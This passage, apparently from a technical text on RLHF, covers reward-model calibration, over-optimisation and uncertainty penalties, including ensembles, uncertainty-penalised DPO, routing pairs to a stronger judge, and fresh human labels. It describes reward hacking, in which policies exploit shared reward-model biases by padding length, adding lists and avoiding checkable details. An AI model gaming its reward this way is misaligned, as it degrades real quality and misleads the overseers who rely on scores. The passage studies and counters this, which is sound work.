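Zhu and colleagues add a constant to all the scores of a chatbot that the reward model overrates, so that its average predicted chance of beating a reference chatbot equals the win rate implied by their ratings. For example, a chatbot rated 50 points below its opponent should win about 43% of the time. If the reward model gives it a 75% chance of winning in each comparison, the constant is about −1.4. They then use the corrected scores to relabel comparisons between the two chatbots on 20,000 prompts, and train the reward model on these comparisons.

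Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that includes misleading differences in style, rose by an average of 0.7 points across the five reward models. The model with the largest initial bias gained most, rising from 69.9% to 71.5%, compared with 70.0% after training on uncorrected labels. Another model scored 65.2% with either set of labels, and the one with the smallest bias got slightly worse. The correction seems to help when the bias is large. This calibration is still coarse, because one constant can fix a chatbot's average win rate while leaving the predictions for individual prompts wrong.

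Developers can check for such failures by calculating the ECE separately for each source of responses, subject and group of labellers. Results for small groups need careful interpretation because a frequency of 70% across 50 comparisons has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Even if 20 groups are all perfectly calibrated, on average one will fall outside its 95% interval by chance.

### New data and further training

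A model that is calibrated on old data may be miscalibrated on new data. In Furuta and colleagues' trial, the ordinary DPO policy's accuracy fell to 62% on comparisons with GPT-4's plans. If its confidence had stayed at 94%, it would have been 32 percentage points too high.

A temperature fitted to old data will no longer correct a model's predictions if its calibration changes on a new policy's responses. If predictions of 90% were correct 75% of the time on the old data, a temperature of 2 would lower them to 75%. If they are correct only 60% of the time on the new responses, the adjusted prediction is still 15 points too high, and the temperature should be about 5.4. Detecting this error requires labels on the new responses.

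A model can be well calibrated on some kinds of new cases and poorly calibrated on others, and further training can destroy its calibration. Shi, Zhang and colleagues showed both in a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They trained a small language model to predict the outcome of a simulated robot pushing a cube past an obstacle. On layouts it had never seen, its estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers varied the distance to the edge of the table instead, the error rose to 29 points, hardly better than the 31 points of a constant guess.

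They then trained the model further on layouts it already predicted well, using comparisons of possible outcomes and the Bradley–Terry loss. A simulated judge always preferred the outcome closer to what had really happened. Although the judge was truthful, this training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that did not occur in any of the 80 simulated variations of a situation. An outcome can win many comparisons by resembling the real one without ever happening. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule avoided this error.

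The damage was mostly to calibration rather than to the order of the risks. The retrained model rejected too many safe pushes when it used the cut-off that had suited the original model. Choosing a new cut-off recovered the loss but required knowing the true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. A developer who sets a cut-off on p, for example to decide which comparisons people should review, faces the same problem and should check the cut-off against fresh labels whenever the reward model changes.

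## Reward uncertainty when a policy is trained

A held-out test measures how well a reward model scores responses like those in its training data, but training a policy changes the responses. The policy learns to produce whatever scores highest, which includes both good responses and responses that the reward model overrates. With enough training, the policy's true quality can fall while its scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues attribute it to first estimating the reward from data and then optimising the policy against that estimate.

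### How selection finds errors

Suppose the true quality of responses has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same average and spread. The model is then right on average about a random response. But a response with a very high score usually combines good quality with a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normally distributed quality and errors:

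expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's score is twice its expected quality.

| Responses to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The developer could fix this by halving every score, much as temperature scaling does, but that doesn't work when the errors are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 responses are of a familiar kind, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 100 are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 2. The best-scoring unfamiliar response averages 5.6 and the best-scoring familiar one 3.6, so the top-scoring response is nearly always unfamiliar. But the true quality of the best-scoring unfamiliar response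 averages about 1.1, compared with 2.9 for the best-scoring familiar one. A test on random responses would mostly cover the familiar kind and could easily miss the problem.

Training can magnify these errors much more than picking the best of several responses does. The policy that best balances reward against drift multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Overrating a response by 0.5 therefore multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 150, when β is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from using an imperfect reward can grow exponentially with both the size of the error and 1/β.

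### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by letting a reward model with 6 billion weights play the part of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of n responses, the gain followed:

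gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. More training comparisons and larger reward models raised the gold score. A penalty on drift had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the gold score for a given amount of drift.

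They found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M. The developer can then allow about twice as much KL divergence, but the achievable gain rises by only about 41%.

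To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-weight reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on them. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The data clearly show diminishing returns, but for that model they hardly distinguish between the first two formulas. The theory assumes the comparisons are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover active learning. The researchers located each peak using the gold scores, which a developer with human labellers doesn't have.

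### Lowering uncertain scores

If an ensemble's members disagree about a response, the developer can lower the reward for that response so that the policy has less to gain from writing it. Suppose five members score response A at 2, 2, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and response B at 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

| Rule | Reward | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | mean | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Standard-deviation penalty | mean − standard deviation | 1.56 | 0 |
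| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | mean − λ × variance | 1.77 | 0 |
| Lowest member | lowest score | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The mean favours B because a single member scores it very highly, while the other rules favour A. In the example with 1,000 responses, subtracting two standard deviations of error would lower the best unfamiliar score from 5.6 to 1.6 and the best familiar one from 3.6 to 2.6, so a familiar response would usually score highest. Before applying any of these rules, the developer has to remove the arbitrary constant that each member may add to its scores.

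Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores from five reward models: the mean, the mean minus a variance penalty, and the lowest score. Most of the reward models had 44 million weights, the policy had 1.4 billion and the gold model had 7 billion. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles beat the average single model's final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The variance penalty and the lowest score prevented over-optimisation, but the mean didn't when labels were noisy.

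Reinforcement learning with PPO was harder to control. The two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small drift penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also made the policy noticeably worse. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the variance penalty was added. This is direct evidence that, without the variance penalty, the policy moves towards responses on which the members disagree. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later got similar gold scores with three heads on one model and with three separate models.

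Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects the mean, the variance penalty and the lowest score:

reward = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). With β = 1, A gets 1.77 and B gets 1.22. The variance penalty with the matching λ = 0.5 gives B a reward of 0, below every member's score, because B's scores are far from following a bell curve.

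Hahami and colleagues recommend λ = 1/(2β) as a default, with β set to the drift penalty's coefficient, although they note that the two can differ. This default looks doubtful in practice because Coste and colleagues got good results with λ = 0.1 in PPO runs, some of which had a drift penalty of 0.01, where the formula gives λ = 50. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five ensemble members, and penalizing it helps only if the spread reflects the model's epistemic uncertainty.

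Newer methods adjust how strongly each response influences training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates an interval for each reward and uses it to reweight the training signal when training compares a group of responses to one prompt. It reports less reward hacking on three datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards both when the model lacks knowledge and when labellers disagree. More labels would not remove the disagreement, so an answer on a contested subject such as the Pell Grant would keep its low reward, and the policy would learn to avoid such subjects.

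### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members make. If each member's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, then:

error variance of the mean = shared variance + independent variance / number of members

If each member's error variance is 1, half of it shared across the ensemble and half independent, averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.6, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.5. The spread between members reflects only the independent half. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise prove that a large ensemble leads to the ideal policy if the members' errors average out, but that reward hacking persists if the members share a bias.

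Eisenstein and colleagues found such biases in reward models trained on human labels. For summaries, they picked the highest-scoring of many responses and used a larger reward model to compare it with the starting policy's output. The picked response won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. Averaging the five models' scores usually worked about as well as the cautious rules. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, and true quality still fell in some runs, though least often with separately pretrained models.

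The policies exploited patterns that every ensemble member rewarded. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but about half of the policy's answers did after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

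A penalty on distance can help where disagreement fails. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal features h are far from those of the starting policy's responses:

distance = √((h − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − v))

Here v is a reference point and Σ is the covariance of the starting policy's features. The distance grows for unfamiliar responses even if every reward model scores them highly. But it also grows when responses are unfamiliar because they are better, and it misses any error that the features don't capture.

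### Uncertainty penalties in DPO

DPO has no separate reward to lower, so Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, change its loss. An ensemble of reward models estimates the uncertainty u of each response, and the loss becomes:

loss = −log sigmoid(reward gap + margin)

The reward gap is the winner's implied reward minus the loser's. The strength of each update is proportional to sigmoid(−reward gap − margin), so a positive margin makes the update smaller. The table shows this factor at the start of training, when the reward gap is 0.

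| Margin | Only the winner uncertain (u = 1) | Only the loser uncertain (u = 1) | Both uncertain (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Winner's u − loser's u | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Winner's u + loser's u | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Subtracting each response's uncertainty, u, from its reward lowers the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards by the winner's uncertainty minus the loser's. The policy then moves more slowly toward an uncertain winner and more quickly away from an uncertain loser, but the update doesn't change when both are equally uncertain. Using the sum of the two uncertainties instead of the difference always shrinks the update.

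The version Houliston and colleagues prefer multiplies each response's implied reward by e^(u/τ), where τ sets the strength of the effect. At first this strengthens updates on uncertain pairs, although they describe it as weakening them. If both responses are equally uncertain, the multiplication is the same as using a larger β. Doubling β doubles the first update, and the update becomes smaller than in ordinary DPO only after the ordinary reward gap passes about 0.9. The method is better understood as a tighter limit on how far the policy can drift on uncertain pairs.

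The experiments used GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights, trained on Anthropic's comparisons. On 500 test prompts, ordinary DPO had an average reward of −0.001. The best version with the difference margin averaged 0.021, the best with the sum 0.042, and the best with multiplication 0.099. These four averages each had a standard error of about 0.011. The dataset's preferred answers averaged 0.306.

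The same ensemble supplied both the uncertainty estimates and these final scores, so the trial can't show whether people would prefer the responses. One published example suggests they might not. A policy trained with the difference margin was asked which herbs cure cancer and produced a jumbled list of supposed remedies that included "Lampshade". The ensemble gave this list 3.1 and gave the dataset's preferred answer, which warned against using herbs, 0.6. Its members disagreed about equally over the two answers, so a penalty on disagreement would not have corrected the ranking.

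### Asking a stronger judge

Another option is to get a better opinion on the uncertain comparisons. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, do this during policy training with a simple rule:

reward gap = the reward model's estimate if u ≤ threshold, otherwise the judge's verdict

If the judge prefers the first response, the rule uses a large fixed gap, such as 4.6 for 99% confidence. If the judge calls a tie, the gap is 0. The uncertainty u comes from a Bayesian last layer and measures how far a comparison is from the training data. It is meant not to count a comparison as uncertain just because the two responses are closely matched, since a stronger judge can't settle a matter of taste.

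The reward model had 8 billion weights and learned from 6,766 comparisons. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The table compares sending the judge the most uncertain comparisons with sending it the same number chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, none sent | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random sent | Accuracy, all sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
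| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

The judge also took longer on the uncertain comparisons, but routing by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy for the same computing time. These benchmarks have answer keys, and much of the gain on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code, where a reasoning model has a clear advantage.

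The evidence from policy training is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained policies on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the most uncertain 18% of pairs went to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar number of random pairs did. When about 6% of pairs were sent at random, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than without the judge. A better judge shouldn't make the policy worse, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

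The researchers suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding their labels to the reward model's training data, but they didn't test this. Adding the labels would turn routing into active learning on the policy's current responses. Like an ensemble penalty, routing misses errors when the reward model is confident.

### Testing on fresh responses

To find errors the reward model makes with high confidence, the developer needs new labels on a random sample of the policy's current responses. For example, people could compare 1,000 responses from each of three stages of training with responses from the starting policy.

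| Stage of training | Win rate the reward model predicts | Win rate people give |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 62% | 60% |
| Middle | 72% | 66% |
| Late | 82% | 59% |

The reward model's predictions suggest that training should continue. The human labels, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, are precise enough to show that the policy has got worse since the middle stage and that the developer should go back to the policy from that stage. They also show that the reward model is no longer calibrated.

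The labels should come from people or from a judge that learned from different data. Eisenstein and colleagues first used a larger reward model as the judge, trained on the same comparisons as their ensembles. They detected more reward hacking when they replaced it with a language model that hadn't trained on those comparisons. Some checks need no labels, such as tracking the average length of responses and the share that contain lists. Separate tests of ability are also necessary, because a policy's win rate can rise while it loses other skills, as happened in some of Oh and colleagues' runs.

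New labels can also correct errors in the reward model. A penalty steers the policy away from unfamiliar responses, including good ones, so it limits the data that would show which of them are good. The optimistic selection rules add a margin of error to the estimated reward gap, whereas the penalties subtract one. A developer can use both by choosing some comparisons for labelling optimistically and training the policy on cautious rewards. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much when the reward model keeps learning from new labels. Each retrained model has new errors that the policy can exploit, so every round needs its own random test sample.
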